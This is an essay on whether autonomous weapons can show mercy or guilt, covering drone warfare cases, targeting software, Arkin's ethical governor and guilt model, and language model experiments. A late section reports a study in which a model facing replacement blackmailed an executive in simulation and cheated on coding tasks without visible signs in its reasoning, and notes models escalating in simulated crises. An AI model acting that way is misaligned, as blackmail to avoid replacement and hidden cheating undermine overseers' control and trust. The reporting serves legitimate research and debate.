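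In the war in Ukraine, both sides now routinely kill with small drones that drop grenades or explode on impact, and the pilot usually watches the victim through a camera until the last moment. In May 2023, near Bakhmut, the Russian soldier Ruslan Anitin gestured to a Ukrainian drone after an attack on his trench. *The Wall Street Journal* reported that the drone's operators stopped attacking, dropped a note telling him to follow it, and led him to Ukrainian lines while his own side fired at him. One operator said he had felt sorry for Anitin although he was an enemy. Ukraine had already published instructions for surrendering to a drone, and other Russians have used them.

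Sparing Anitin was partly an act of mercy and partly a legal duty. The law forbade the operators to attack him once he had clearly surrendered. But a small drone cannot take a prisoner, and they could have told themselves that his gestures were ambiguous. Instead, they spent time and risked a drone to get him out alive. A machine could be programmed to recognise raised hands, but Anitin had to improvise gestures to persuade someone that he really was surrendering.

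Russian drone operators have also used the same kind of camera to hunt people in and around Kherson, a city across the river Dnipro from Russian positions. They have chased pedestrians, cyclists, cars and ambulances. In May 2025 the UN's commission of inquiry on Ukraine found that these attacks had killed almost 150 civilians since the previous July and amounted to crimes against humanity. The operators could see whom they were attacking. Russian Telegram channels posted some of the footage, and residents call the attacks a "human safari".

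The view through the camera was similar in Bakhmut and Kherson, but the operators' orders and intentions differed. Seeing a victim gives an operator the chance to spare him, which the user of an autonomous weapon may never get, but it also helps an operator who enjoys the chase to aim better. Such cases cannot show which reaction is more common. Ukraine has good reasons to publicise surrenders, since publicity may encourage more of them, and nobody films an operator quietly turning his drone away.

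The Kherson attacks are also a weak argument for autonomous weapons. A weapon that reliably followed a rule against attacking civilians would have spared the cyclists, but commanders who wanted them dead would not have installed that rule.

### Software that recommends targets

In April 2024, the journalist Yuval Abraham reported in *+972 Magazine* that an Israeli system called Lavender recommended people to attack. His sources, six unnamed intelligence officers who had served in the war in Gaza, said that it had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants because they shared features with known militants. By their account, the army knew from checking a sample that about one in ten was wrong. Some officers spent around 20 seconds on each name before approving a strike, often only to check that the target was a man. The army often bombed the men at home, with their families.

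The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said analysts had to check each target independently. The officers' accounts agree on the main points, but outsiders cannot verify the figures. Human Rights Watch reports in *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) that it has also documented Israel's military use of automated digital tools.

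One officer told Abraham that everyone there had lost people in the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023. He said the machine had made its selections coldly, "and that made it easier". His remark is unusually direct evidence that software can remove hesitation. His case also shows why a person in the loop may be no protection, since he was grieving, perhaps angry, and had 20 seconds to decide.

But people, not the software, decided how many bystanders the army would accept killing. According to Abraham's sources, commanders permitted strikes expected to kill 15 or 20 civilians for a single junior militant. A stricter policy would have saved lives even with the same list of names. Lavender mainly supplied enough targets for the policy to cause deaths on a large scale.

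The American equivalent is Project Maven, which sifts data from many sensors to propose targets. In *On the Pitfalls of Technophilic Reason*, Schwarz and Renic (2025) report that its users may have to authorise as many as 80 targets in an hour, or one every 45 seconds, in a "rapid staccato of 'Accept, Accept, Accept.'" The figure is an estimate of what the system allows, not a measurement of how fast officers have worked in a real war. The officer can still decline in principle, which might be enough for Shany and Shereshevsky, but it is hard to see how he could attend to anybody as a person at that speed.

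Heller agrees that such an officer adds little. He cites research showing that people, including experts, tend to trust automated recommendations without checking them, even when warned. The more accurate the machine, the less its users check. Warnings that the machine may be wrong can also lead people to ignore good information, as he thinks the crew of the *Vincennes* did. Heller concludes that human control during an attack is hopeless and that people should do their thinking earlier, whereas critics usually conclude that people need more time and knowledge to exercise control. He borrows the idea of "meaningful human certification" from the engineer Mary Cummings. Under this approach, before anyone activates the weapon, people choose a lawful target or class of targets and make sure that the weapon can attack it at least as well as soldiers could.

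Certification is attractive because people who are rested and safe reason better than people under fire, and they would have time to think carefully about civilians. But like a programmer, they would have only a category of people in mind. Thompson acted because he saw what was happening to people in a village that day, which no earlier meeting could have shown him. The argument also assumes that those who set the rules want to protect civilians. Being out of danger does not ensure this, since the commanders who set the limits that Abraham describes were not under fire either.

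### Systematic killing and moral skill

Renic and Schwarz think this debate has concentrated too much on rage. Many of the worst killings in history were cold and orderly, though defenders of autonomous weapons are right that passion leads soldiers to commit atrocities. Renic and Schwarz worry about systems of violence in which classifying people and killing them efficiently have become the main concern. They argue that such a system weakens restraint by reducing the people it targets to members of a category, so that their individual innocence no longer counts, and by making its operators feel less responsible.

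For the second effect they draw on the psychologist Herbert Kelman, who in 1973 described three processes that weaken moral inhibitions against violence.

- **Authorization.** People surrender their judgement to an authority that orders or approves the killing.
- **Routinization.** The work is divided into small technical tasks, so there are few moments at which anyone has to decide anything.
- **Dehumanization.** The victims come to seem less than human, and the killers lose their sense of being people who make choices.

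Renic and Schwarz find these processes in several wars. During the Boer War, British troops swept the countryside for guerrillas and measured success by a weekly "bag", as if they were shooting game. In Vietnam, American commanders measured progress by the number of enemy dead. This rewarded units for killing, and soldiers often treated anyone in peasant clothes as a possible enemy. In the American drone programme, officials first justified strikes as a response to confirmed top-level terrorists, but the standard slipped as strikes became routine. Barack Obama later said the machinery had become too easy to use and that he had to remind people that it "isn't target practice". An intelligence source said analysts stopped using a target's name and called him a "selector".

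Autonomous weapons would, in their view, intensify all this. For example, engineers would train an image classifier on pictures labelled "enemy". The classifier would then process a man as an array of numbers and calculate the probability that he belonged to that category. Operators would defer to a machine they did not understand, much as Kelman's subjects deferred to a superior. Doubts about who someone is now give a soldier a reason to stop and think, but the machine would reduce them to a percentage.

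The argument fits the officer who said that Lavender made it easier, and it identifies a danger that a focus on angry soldiers misses. But Renic and Schwarz chose their examples because the killing in them was bad, so the examples cannot show how often a systematic approach makes killing worse. Systems also restrain armies, as lists of protected hospitals do. The training in Iraq was systematic too, and leaders working from one script apparently got soldiers to treat civilians better. Renic and Schwarz accept that the laws of war are a system, valuable because individual judgement so often fails. In Vietnam, the fault lay largely in the goal rather than in the counting, since an army that rewarded its units for every civilian they kept alive would get quite different results.

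They also concede that dehumanization in the drone programme occurred mainly among policymakers, and that crews often describe intimacy and strain. This makes their case more plausible in one respect, since a crew's feelings can do little against a policy that treats people as selectors. But it also means keeping a person at the controls would not solve the problem.

Near the end of their article, they write that autonomous weapons are dangerous because the weapons lack the capacity to relent, not because they will fall short too often, which systems run by people constantly do. That is an argument in principle, whereas their historical argument predicts that restraint will decline and would be weakened if it did not.

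Soldiers who stop making decisions to kill may also lose the ability to make them well. The philosopher Shannon Vallor called this moral deskilling in 2013. She argued that virtues such as courage and restraint need practice, as a craft does, so an army that leaves hard decisions to machines may later have nobody able to make them. Renic and Schwarz likewise fear that soldiers in such a system will become morally inert.

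Nobody seems to have measured moral deskilling in soldiers, so the evidence comes from analogy. In 2014 Stephen Casner and colleagues tested airline pilots who normally relied on automation. The pilots had kept most of their manual flying skill, but many had trouble with mental tasks, such as tracking the aircraft's position. Moral judgement is presumably more like the mental tasks.

However, fighting probably does not make soldiers better at restraint the way navigating makes pilots better at navigation. In the Iraqi survey, those who had seen the most combat were the most likely to mistreat civilians. Combat gives soldiers practice in killing and hating as well as in holding fire. The argument is more convincing for sergeants and officers, who learn from experience how to calm frightened soldiers and when to stop an attack. An army whose officers had only supervised machines might lose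 that knowledge, and would badly need it if the machines failed.

### An illustration, and the missing count

A hypothetical example shows how to compare the civilians saved by soldiers' compassion with those better weapons might save. Suppose an army of soldiers kills 100 civilians in a campaign. If McNeal's estimate applies, 70 of them die because somebody mistook them for fighters or their home for a military target. Suppose also that autonomous weapons would halve the deaths from these mistakes and leave the other 30 deaths unchanged. The machines would then kill 65 civilians, which is 35 fewer. The soldiers would have the better record only if their compassion saved more than 35 civilians whom the machines would have killed.

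The result depends heavily on the assumptions. Larry Lewis, an analyst of civilian casualties whom Heller also cites, estimated that misidentification caused about 50% of civilian casualties in Afghanistan. If machines halved those mistakes, they would save 25 of every 100 civilians killed, so soldiers would have to save more than 25 through compassion to do better. If the machines also prevented ten deliberate murders, the threshold would rise by ten. If they made as many mistakes as soldiers, soldiers would do better by saving even one person through compassion. Both estimates come from American operations, in which mistakes probably cause a larger share of deaths than in wars where armies attack civilians on purpose.

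Schwarz and Renic would object to the assumption that machines halve the mistakes. They quote the systems theorist Stafford Beer, who held that the purpose of a system is what it does, and they insist on comparing soldiers with the weapons armies actually use rather than with a perfect one. That is fair, and nobody has published wartime figures that settle how many mistakes such weapons make. Compassion should also be judged by how it works in practice, because critics of the weapons tend to describe it at its best.

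The people whom compassion saves are not among the 100 dead, so their number could be much larger than 35, or close to zero. It should include only people whom soldiers spare but a weapon that obeyed the law would still kill, such as a child who has picked up a gun, or a family living beside a lawful target, if their deaths would not be legally excessive. A farmer whom the weapon recognised as a farmer would not count, because it would spare him too. Compassion may also prevent misidentifications, as when a soldier looks twice because he dreads killing a child. The record that the machine has to beat already includes this effect, since without compassion there might have been 80 mistaken deaths instead of 70.

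Nobody has counted the civilians whom soldiers have spared, and doing so would be difficult. A spared civilian often walks home without knowing that anyone had aimed at him, and leaves none of the traces that a death may leave, such as a body, a grieving family or an investigation. The soldier has little reason to report it, and if he disobeyed an order he has a good reason to keep quiet. He may not know himself whether he held fire out of pity, doubt or fear of a court martial. Researchers could search records for strikes that drone crews called off and ask the crews why soon after each one, with a promise of anonymity. That would give a rough figure for one kind of weapon, but the researchers would still have to guess what a machine would have done in each case.

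## Attempts to build restraint and guilt into weapon software

Engineers can build a weapon that holds fire without settling whether machines can feel. Ronald Arkin of the Georgia Institute of Technology has made the most complete attempt to have software act as a conscience. In his final report to the US Army, which funded the project, Arkin (2009, *An Ethical Basis for Autonomous System Deployment*) describes an artificial "conscience" that might let robots act more humanely than people do under severe stress. Its two main parts are an ethical governor, which checks each attack before the weapon fires, and an ethical adaptor, which takes weapons away from the robot after it has done more harm than predicted.

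### The ethical governor

Arkin named the governor after the device that kept James Watt's steam engine within safe limits. Arkin's governor sits between the software that proposes an attack and the hardware that carries it out, so the weapon cannot fire unless the governor lets the command through. *Moral Decision-making in Autonomous Systems* (Arkin, Ulam and Wagner, 2012) describes four checks.

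1. The governor asks whether the robot has identified the target with enough certainty. If not, it holds fire, and the robot may try to get a better look.
2. It compares the attack with a list of prohibitions from the laws of war and the rules of engagement. One of these forbids attacking a target near a cultural landmark. A single violation stops the attack.
3. It looks for a rule of engagement that requires the attack. If there is none, it holds fire.
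4. It searches the available weapons, firing patterns and release positions for the combination most likely to destroy the target with the least harm to civilians. If even the best option would do too much harm for a target of that importance, it blocks the attack.

When the governor blocks an attack, it notifies the operator which rule applied. If the target has surrendered or is wounded, it sends friendly forces a request to take him prisoner.

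Arkin and his colleagues tried the governor on a simulated drone whose basic software attacked every enemy it identified. In one scenario, loosely based on a real event, the drone found enemy soldiers at a funeral in an area where it was allowed to strike. The governor blocked the attack because the soldiers were in a cemetery, which counted as a cultural landmark. A human operator might also have spared them, but probably because they were burying someone. If the funeral had been in an open field, the landmark rule would not have protected them.

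In another simulation, an enemy convoy stood between a hospital, a crowded apartment building and a parked taxi. The governor found a release position that spared both buildings but could kill whoever was in the taxi. It allowed the attack because the mission's rules permitted a small amount of civilian harm.

The third check partly addresses Shany and Shereshevsky's worry that autonomous weapons would attack everything the law permits. Under Arkin's design, the weapon attacks a lawful target only if a rule of engagement requires it, so commanders can keep the killing well below the legal limit. But if a rule requires an attack and the other checks allow it, the weapon fires. Mercy applies only to targets that may be either attacked or spared. The software has no such category, so any mercy has to come from the commanders who write the rules.

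All these tests were simulations. Arkin and his colleagues assumed that the robot could accurately tell combatants from civilians, which they said was beyond the technology of the time in most situations. The tests therefore show that the software applied its rules as written, but not that it would recognise a cemetery from the air or behave more humanely than soldiers, as Arkin hypothesised. *Criticizing Ethics According to Artificial Intelligence* (2024) asks how a governor could classify people correctly in a war where fighters wear no uniform. Soldiers have the same difficulty, but even a governor with good rules will apply the wrong ones to a farmer it misclassifies as a fighter.

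*Humanitarian Algorithms* (2014) objects that the governor is a bottleneck, since it can only block attacks and may block many legitimate ones. Arkin's group intended the bottleneck, to force a second opinion before the weapon fires. Whether blocking too much is a serious fault depends on the mission. A drone hunting for stray convoys can miss a few without much loss, but if a drone is guarding a village against a massacre, villagers may die because a shot was wrongly blocked.

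### The guilt model, with an example

The adaptor deals with attacks that the governor approved but that went badly. Arkin and Ulam (2009) presented a prototype in *An ethical adaptor*. They chose guilt because it concerns a particular act and tends to change what people do afterwards. The robot's "guilt" is a number it stores, and Arkin and his colleagues state that the robot does not experience guilt.

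After each strike, the robot estimates the harm from its own sensors and from reports by people on the ground. It compares this estimate with the one it made before firing. For each type of harm, guilt increases if

actual harm − predicted harm > tolerance

where the tolerance can be zero. The adaptor then calculates how much guilt to add:

guilt = a × (β − θ)

β = σ₁n₁ + σ₂n₂ + σ₃n₃ + σ₄n₄ + τ

Here *β* is the seriousness of what happened. Each *n* is the amount of one kind of harm, and each *σ* is the weight given to it. The term *τ* comes from the operator, and *θ* is a threshold that someone sets for the robot before the mission. The factor *a* is 1 for a mission of low military importance, 0.75 for medium importance and 0.5 for high importance, so the same harm produces less guilt when the mission matters more. The psychologists Smits and De Boeck had used the same expression, *a*(*β*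 − *θ*), to predict how likely a person is to feel guilty, but the adaptor uses it as the amount of guilt.

In the test scenario the four weights were as follows.

- Each casualty on the robot's own side had an infinite weight, so a single one would disarm the robot.
- Each civilian casualty had a weight of 1.
- Civilian casualties beyond what the target's importance allowed had a weight of 50 for each degree of excess.
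- Damage to civilian buildings beyond what it allowed had a weight of 25 for each degree of excess.

Arkin and colleagues chose these numbers arbitrarily and warn against using them in a real system. In their scenario, a drone helicopter carrying bombs, missiles and a machine gun predicts no harm to civilians and bombs an enemy unit. Two civilians die and a nearby building is badly damaged. The mission is of medium importance, and *θ* and *τ* are zero, so the strike adds 0.75 × (2 × 1 + 1 × 50 + 1 × 25) = 57.75 points, which is enough to disable the bombs. The drone then uses a missile, which also does more harm than predicted. The total reaches the maximum of 100, which disables all the drone's weapons.

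The table gives a longer example to show the stages more clearly. It uses the published formula, weights and first strike, but the second and third strikes are hypothetical. The levels at which weapons shut off (40 for bombs, 70 for missiles and 100 for all weapons) are also hypothetical.

| Strike | Harm done | Guilt added | Total | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Bomb | Two civilians die and a building is damaged, all unexpectedly | 0.75 × (2 + 50 + 25) = 57.75 | 57.75 | No more bombs |
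| 2. Missile | One civilian dies, as predicted and allowed, but a building suffers more damage than allowed | 0.75 × (1 + 0 + 25) = 19.5 | 77.25 | No more missiles |
| 3. Machine gun | One civilian dies unexpectedly | 0.75 × (1 + 50 + 0) = 38.25 | 115.5 | No weapons left |

The total cannot fall during the mission unless an operator overrides it. A disarmed robot can still do reconnaissance, and it gets its weapons back after a review.

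### How close this comes to guilt

The adaptor resembles penalty points on a driving licence, which accumulate with each offence until the driver loses the licence. The points are not a form of remorse, but they do keep some dangerous drivers off the road. Taking large bombs away from a robot that has twice misjudged their effects is likewise a sensible precaution.

The number may work better than the emotion in one respect. Guilty people sometimes hide what they did or persuade themselves that the victim deserved it, whereas the adaptor can only make the robot less destructive. Even this has a drawback, because soldiers on the ground may have been relying on the weapons the adaptor withdraws.

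The mechanism is much less successful as a copy of guilt, because it responds to outcomes the governor did not predict. If the taxi driver in the convoy simulation had died as predicted, and nothing else had gone wrong, the robot's own assessment would have added no guilt. By contrast, Brandon Bryant, the drone operator who watched a man bleed to death after a strike, was troubled by an attack that apparently went as intended.

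For the same reason, the adaptor cannot reproduce how guilt restrains people in advance. Someone who expects to feel terrible about hurting a child may hold back, as Hoffman's account of childhood suggests. An engineer could make the robot calculate its guilt before each strike, but the result would always be zero, because the calculation counts only harm beyond what was predicted, and before a strike there is only the prediction. The governor does consider harm in advance, but only to check that it is within the limit.

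The factor for military importance is also odd, because a person can believe that a killing was necessary and feel no less guilty about it. If the mission in the example had been highly important, the first strike would have added 0.5 × 77 = 38.5 points, and the drone would have kept its bombs. Importance also counts in favour of the attack twice, since the governor already permits more harm for more important targets.

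Guilt also makes people think about what they did wrong and try to make amends, but the adaptor does neither. Arkin and colleagues planned a review in which the robot's errors could lead to new prohibitions, but they had not built it. Without it, a robot that mistook a crowded house for an empty one would be just as likely to make the same mistake again, though with a smaller weapon. An engineer could add a limited form of amends by making the robot report where the injured are. Even so, a guilty soldier may think for years about a particular victim's face, while the adaptor's guilt total would be the same whichever two civilians had died.

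### What a mercy rule would need

Arkin and colleagues acknowledge that their design includes no model of compassion, and that some people may consider this a serious deficit in a battlefield robot. They reply that compassion is largely written into the laws of war, so a robot that obeys those laws shows compassion for civilians and the wounded. This may be a fair answer for those groups, but not for the German at Anzio, whom the law did not protect.

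Arkin hopes to model compassion and empathy mainly in machines other than weapons. In *Moral Emotions for Robots*, he discusses them for machines that look after children and old people. *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* (2018) describes a later governor that monitored how patients with Parkinson's disease and their caregivers interacted.

The governor could include the rule imagined for Anzio, protecting unarmed soldiers at rest, as another prohibition, perhaps on condition that they pose no immediate danger to friendly forces. The rule is easy to write, but every part of it depends on something that is hard for a weapon to sense. A man who looks unarmed may be lying on his rifle, and someone lying still may be asleep, wounded or waiting in ambush. Whether he is dangerous depends on where he will go next and whom he will tell.

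Whoever writes the rule must also decide how certain the weapon has to be, how much extra danger their own soldiers should accept, and when the protection ends. Suppose that of 100 enemy soldiers lying in the grass, 80 are resting and 20 are waiting in ambush, and the weapon cannot tell which are which. If one in ten of those waiting kills a soldier on the weapon's side, sparing all 100 leads to two deaths, leaving aside what the spared men do later in the war. Some governments might accept two deaths, but if the enemy learns about the rule and hides more ambushes this way, so that 70 of the 100 are waiting, the number rises to seven.

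Enemy soldiers could lawfully exploit a mercy rule by pretending to rest. The law prohibits perfidy, which includes pretending to surrender in order to kill, because the pretence abuses a protection that the law grants. Resting soldiers have no such protection, so pretending to rest is an ordinary ruse, like camouflage.

Enemies can exploit a soldier's pity too, but they cannot be sure which soldier will feel it, and one who has been tricked will be warier next time. The same trick would work on a thousand weapons with the same software until somebody changed the rule. Keeping the rule secret would help, but then enemy soldiers could not draw any hope from it.

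Some rules would also endanger the people they are meant to protect. If weapons never fired at anyone who looked younger than fifteen, an armed group would have a reason to use children to carry its ammunition. Similarly, an enemy could disarm a drone that used the guilt model by keeping hostages beside his vehicles and letting the drone kill them.

One advantage of a weapon is that its owners can risk losing it. A drone could watch a resting man for an hour, warn him to stay where he is and fire only if he reached for a rifle. That would reduce the danger to soldiers without requiring anyone to trust the man. But the drone could do nothing else while it watched him, so an army short of drones would be tempted to shoot.

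### Whether a weapon could refuse an order

Soldiers have a duty to refuse orders that are clearly unlawful. The governor seems able to do the same, since it would block an attack on a hospital whoever ordered it. In Arkin's survey for the army project, 59% of respondents thought an autonomous robot should have the right to refuse an order it finds unethical. The typical respondent was an American or western European man in his twenties or thirties who liked robots, so the figure is weak evidence of wider opinion.

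Lin, Abney and Bekey (2008), in a report for the US Navy, discuss a case in which an officer orders a robot to attack a house where insurgents are hiding. The robot refuses because its sensors detect many children inside, whom the officer may not know about. Heller also thinks that weapons could refuse unlawful orders.

Johnson and Axinn claim that a programmed machine can only mimic moral action. If so, the governor can block an order but cannot make a moral decision to refuse it. Purves and colleagues hold that no set of rules captures moral judgement, which implies that a weapon would carry out some wrongful orders that its rules failed to describe.

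If Arkin's robot refuses to fire on the hospital, the patients are protected whether or not it has anything like a conscience, so their safety depends on who can overrule it. Hyman, a science writer, reports that two people together could overrule a refusal, and that military lawyers would receive a message about it. This might well stop a lieutenant who ordered a massacre, if his army wanted to obey the law. It would not stop a government that wanted to fire on protesters, because the government would control both the rules and the weapons. General Xu's superiors could replace him when he refused to lead his troops into Beijing, but they could not reprogram him as a government could reprogram a robot.

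An officer could also bypass the governor without changing its rules. If he listed every adult in a village as an identified fighter, the software might not flag an order to attack them as unlawful. Hugh Thompson, the pilot who intervened at My Lai, could see for himself that the people on the ground were villagers. The robot at the insurgents' house can also check what it is told, but only because its sensors are good enough to contradict the officer's account.

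Englert, Siebert and Ziegler (2014) argue in *Logical Limitations to Machine Ethics with Consequences to Lethal Autonomous Weapons* that no machine could always make the right choice. They imagine a reformed villain who writes software for a railway switch. A robot must detain her if the software would ever send a train towards workers on the track, and release her if it would not. Although the robot can read the whole program, no algorithm can always give it the right answer, because such an algorithm could also determine whether any given program will eventually stop. This is the halting problem, which no algorithm can solve.

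The halting problem has no general solution. Suppose a perfect checker could determine whether any program would stop on a given input. A programmer could use it to write a contrary program that takes another program's code and checks whether that program would stop when given its own code. If the result is yes, the contrary program runs forever, and if the result is no, it stops. When the contrary program is given its own code, either result is wrong, so a perfect checker cannot exist.

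Englert and colleagues admit that their railway case is artificial. Their result rules out a method that works for every program, but engineers can still prove properties of a particular short program, such as a governor with a few dozen rules. A robot that could not reach an answer could also ask a person. The argument therefore leaves open whether weapons can refuse unlawful orders, though it is a good reason to distrust anyone who promises that they always will.

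### Hesitation and empathy as design goals

Almeida, Mendonça and Filgueiras (2025) believe that moral decisions depend on an ability to hesitate that only humans have. In *Lethal Autonomous Weapons and the 'Right for Machine Hesitation'*, they accept that a machine can run extra checks but deny that it can pause to reflect. Despite the title, they call for a human right to hesitation rather than a machine that hesitates.

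Machines can delay too long to prevent harm. In 2014 the roboticist Alan Winfield and colleagues tested a small robot that simulated the results of its possible actions before choosing one. Its task was to keep other robots, which stood in for people, from falling into a hole. The robot coped well when one was in danger, but when two were, it sometimes kept switching between them, and in 14 of 33 trials both fell in.

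A delay is useful only if something can change during it. A soldier who hesitates may notice that the man in his sights is holding up his trousers. A weapon could use the time to collect more data or, better, to ask a person whenever a scene looked unlike those its designers had tested. But armies want autonomy partly because jamming cuts the link between drones and their operators. If nobody answered, the weapon would have to hold fire, which few armies would accept during an attack.

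In *Cross Fertilizing Empathy from Brain to Machine as a Value Alignment Strategy*, Gonier, Adduci and LoCascio (2021) argue that moral decisions require empathy, so it should be a goal in designing AI of every kind, and that engineers should model it on the human brain. At a minimum, they want a machine to understand how its actions will affect people's feelings. This understanding, called cognitive empathy, would not be enough to make a weapon hold fire.

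More usefully, they suggest an "empathetic Turing test" that would compare machines' capacity for empathy with that of ordinary people. For weapons, researchers could give soldiers and software the same recorded scenes and compare when each would hold fire. Including scenes like Orwell's would show whether the software ever spared someone for a reason nobody had listed.

*Mechanical Conscience* (2026), which concerns machine intelligence in general, proposes a "mechanical guilt" that adds up over time how far a system's behaviour deviates from what is acceptable. Arkin and Ulam's adaptor also keeps a running total, but its self-assessment is triggered only by unexpected harm. If a weapon's total also included near misses, such as a bomb that landed closer to a school than planned, the weapon could lose the use of its bombs before anyone died.

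### Restraint in existing weapons

Arkin told Hyman he did not know whether the Pentagon intended to use his design. Shield AI (2023), a company that sells autonomous military technology, wrote that guided munitions could follow a laser or fly to a coordinate "but little else". It said an intelligent weapon could be instructed to strike only if it confirmed an enemy vehicle at the location, and otherwise to abort.

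Some older weapons already had functions similar to the governor's checks on what a target is and whether the weapon may attack it. Britain's Brimstone missile, in service since 2005, can search a set area for armoured vehicles and destroy itself if it finds none. The SGR-A1, a South Korean sentry gun, could reportedly recognise raised arms as a sign of surrender. Neither function keeps a record of past harm.

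A guilt model would be useless in a missile or an exploding drone, which attacks only once. It would suit armed drones and ground robots that return from their missions. An army could keep one guilt total for a whole fleet, so that a few bad strikes would disable every drone running the same software. That would be drastic, but air forces already ground an entire type of aircraft when a crash suggests the others share the fault.

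## Experiments on empathy and lethal choices in language models

Arkin's governor withholds fire only under rules that people wrote for it. A language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, has no such rules. Its developers train it to predict the next words in an enormous amount of human writing, and then to answer questions and follow instructions. It can therefore respond to a detail that no rule mentions, such as a soldier running with one boot missing, but it would not necessarily spare him.

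Researchers have studied what language models write to people in distress, how the models' internal concepts of emotion affect their behaviour, and what the models do when they command simulated armies. These experiments all used text models in laboratories and simulations, and none tested a fielded weapon.

### Compassionate replies

People often rate a machine's written sympathy more highly than a person's. *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* (Ovsyannikova, Oldemburgo de Mello and Inzlicht, 2025) compared replies from people and from a version of OpenAI's GPT-4 to ten short accounts of personal experiences, half happy and half unhappy. In two of the four studies, the human replies came from five people chosen from ten for their compassionate writing. In the other two, they came from trained volunteers at a Toronto crisis line. In total, 556 readers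 rated the compassion of the replies from 1 to 5.

GPT-4's replies scored higher in all four studies. In the third, which used the crisis volunteers and had the most readers, they averaged 4.08 against 3.47. The lead was larger for unhappy experiences. Labels showing who wrote each reply reduced the lead from 0.83 points to 0.38. In the last study every reader saw the labels, and they still rated GPT-4's replies as more caring than the volunteers'.

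The readers were rating replies to other people's troubles. When people rate replies to themselves, the machine's lead can disappear. Ovsyannikova and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which recipients felt equally heard by AI and by a person once they knew which was which. Crisis volunteers also normally help people by telephone, where they can ask questions and use their tone of voice. Their written replies scored no better than those of the selected amateurs, so beating them in writing is less impressive than it sounds.

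GPT-4's replies differed from the human ones in both wording and authorship. Matan Rubin, Anat Perry and colleagues isolated the effect of perceived authorship in *Comparing the Value of Perceived Human versus AI-Generated Empathy* (2025). They ran nine studies with 6,282 people, in which AI generated the replies but some participants believed that a person had written them. The Hebrew University Psychology Department (2025) reports that participants found identical messages more empathic, supportive and authentic if they thought the author was human. According to the version in *Nature Human Behaviour* (2025), most of the effect came from replies that stressed shared feeling and care. Participants who merely suspected that AI had helped a human author also felt less supported. According to Workplace Insight's *People put a value on human connection*, some would wait days or weeks for a person's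 reply when a chatbot could answer at once.

These results are compatible. People rate a reply lower when they think a machine wrote it, but GPT-4's replies were good enough to be rated higher than the human ones anyway. Perry's argument about the effort empathy takes would explain the penalty. But the whole task in these studies was to write a kind reply, so they cannot show how a model would treat someone it had power over.

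### Emotion concepts inside a model

A model could write kindly because it has learned which phrases people find kind. *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar et al., 2026) examined the internal workings of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to find out whether anything deeper affects its behaviour. The researchers work for Anthropic, which makes the model.

As a model processes text, each word or part of a word produces a long list of numbers called activations. The researchers chose 171 words for emotions and had the model write 1,200 short stories for each, about characters who felt that emotion. They recorded the activations and looked for what was distinctive about each emotion. For desperation, the calculation was roughly

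*v* = average activations in stories about desperation − average activations across all the emotions

They also removed patterns that were common in unemotional text. The result, *v*, is a direction in the space of possible activations, and the researchers could measure how strongly any new text pushed the model in that direction. They could also push it themselves while it was writing, which they call steering:

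new activations = old activations + *s* × *v*

The strength *s* is relative to the usual size of the activations, so 0.05 is a fairly small push. If the push changes the model's behaviour, the direction helps produce that behaviour; otherwise, the direction may only be a by-product.

One check used a cheerful message from someone who had taken Tylenol, a painkiller, and wanted help getting more. When the researchers changed only the dose, from 1,000 mg to a life-threatening 8,000 mg, the direction for "terrified" became much more active, although the writer still said he felt great. The activation therefore reflected more than the mood of the message. This resembles the empathy with a person's situation that Slote allows.

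Steering had large effects. In one test, the model acts as an email assistant at a fictional company and learns that the company is about to replace it and that the executive in charge is having an affair. Without steering, an earlier version of Sonnet 4.5 blackmailed him in 22% of trials. Steering it towards "desperate" at a strength of 0.05 raised the rate to 72%, and steering it towards "calm" reduced it to zero. Steering away from "nervous" also led to more blackmail, and the model's written reasoning then contained fewer moral doubts. Whether or not Almeida and colleagues are right that only humans can pause to reflect, something in this model restrained its behaviour and could be weakened by steering.

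More warmth did not always improve the model's behaviour. When a user claimed that his paintings predicted disasters, the unsteered model politely suggested coincidence. Strong steering towards "loving" made it encourage him to see his ability as a gift, while steering in the opposite direction made it contradict him more bluntly than usual. Bloom criticises human empathy on similar grounds. A weapon steered towards "loving" might become gentler with everyone, or only with the people described most vividly in the reports it received. These experiments did not involve weapons, so they do not show which would happen.

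Steering could also change the model's behaviour without leaving clear signs in its text. Sofroniew and colleagues gave the model programming tasks that it could not complete honestly. Its rate of cheating rose from about 5% when they steered it strongly away from "desperate" to about 70% when they steered it strongly towards it. But in one example of cheating they examined, the text showed no clear sign of desperation, so someone reading the model's reasoning to check its state of mind would have found nothing wrong.

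Sofroniew and colleagues call these patterns functional emotions and say that they do not imply any experience of emotion. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) gives further reasons for caution. A model can represent fear and attribute it to a user or a fictional character. Steering can also work simply because the model uses concepts of emotion to predict text. A novelist, for example, uses what she knows about fear to decide what a frightened character will do next. Changing her beliefs about fear would change how the character behaves, but neither version would show that the novelist was afraid.

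The findings of Sofroniew and colleagues fit this reading quite well. The directions they found responded to whichever emotion was relevant to the next few words, whether it was attributed to the assistant or to someone else. The researchers found no lasting emotional state that belonged to the assistant.

*Functional Emotion Without Character* calls instead for evidence of internal structure that tracks the system's own history and circumstances, and that human concepts of emotion in the training text cannot fully explain. One observation meets the first requirement. During a long programming job, the direction for "desperate" became more active when the model noted that it had used 501,000 tokens, the units of text that count towards its limit. But a story about a man running out of time would probably have the same effect, so the observation does not meet the second requirement. It also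 comes from one model and one method. Luo Lab's *how emotions affect llms*, a commentary from Stanford, calls it debatable whether such computations can teach us about those in biological brains.

The results are more encouraging for functional empathy, because they suggest that a model's concept of an emotion can change what it does as well as how it sounds. But whoever controls the model could use these concepts to make a weapon more or less merciful, and a commander who found it too reluctant to kill would have a reason to ask an engineer to make it less merciful.

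### Simulated nuclear crises

The earliest of these wargame experiments used models that are now obsolete. In 2024 Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues found that several models tended to escalate simple simulated conflicts. That year Max Lamparth and colleagues also compared models with national security experts in an imaginary crisis between the United States and China. According to Payne's summary in *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), the models were significantly more aggressive than the experts and very sensitive to how the researchers described the scenario.

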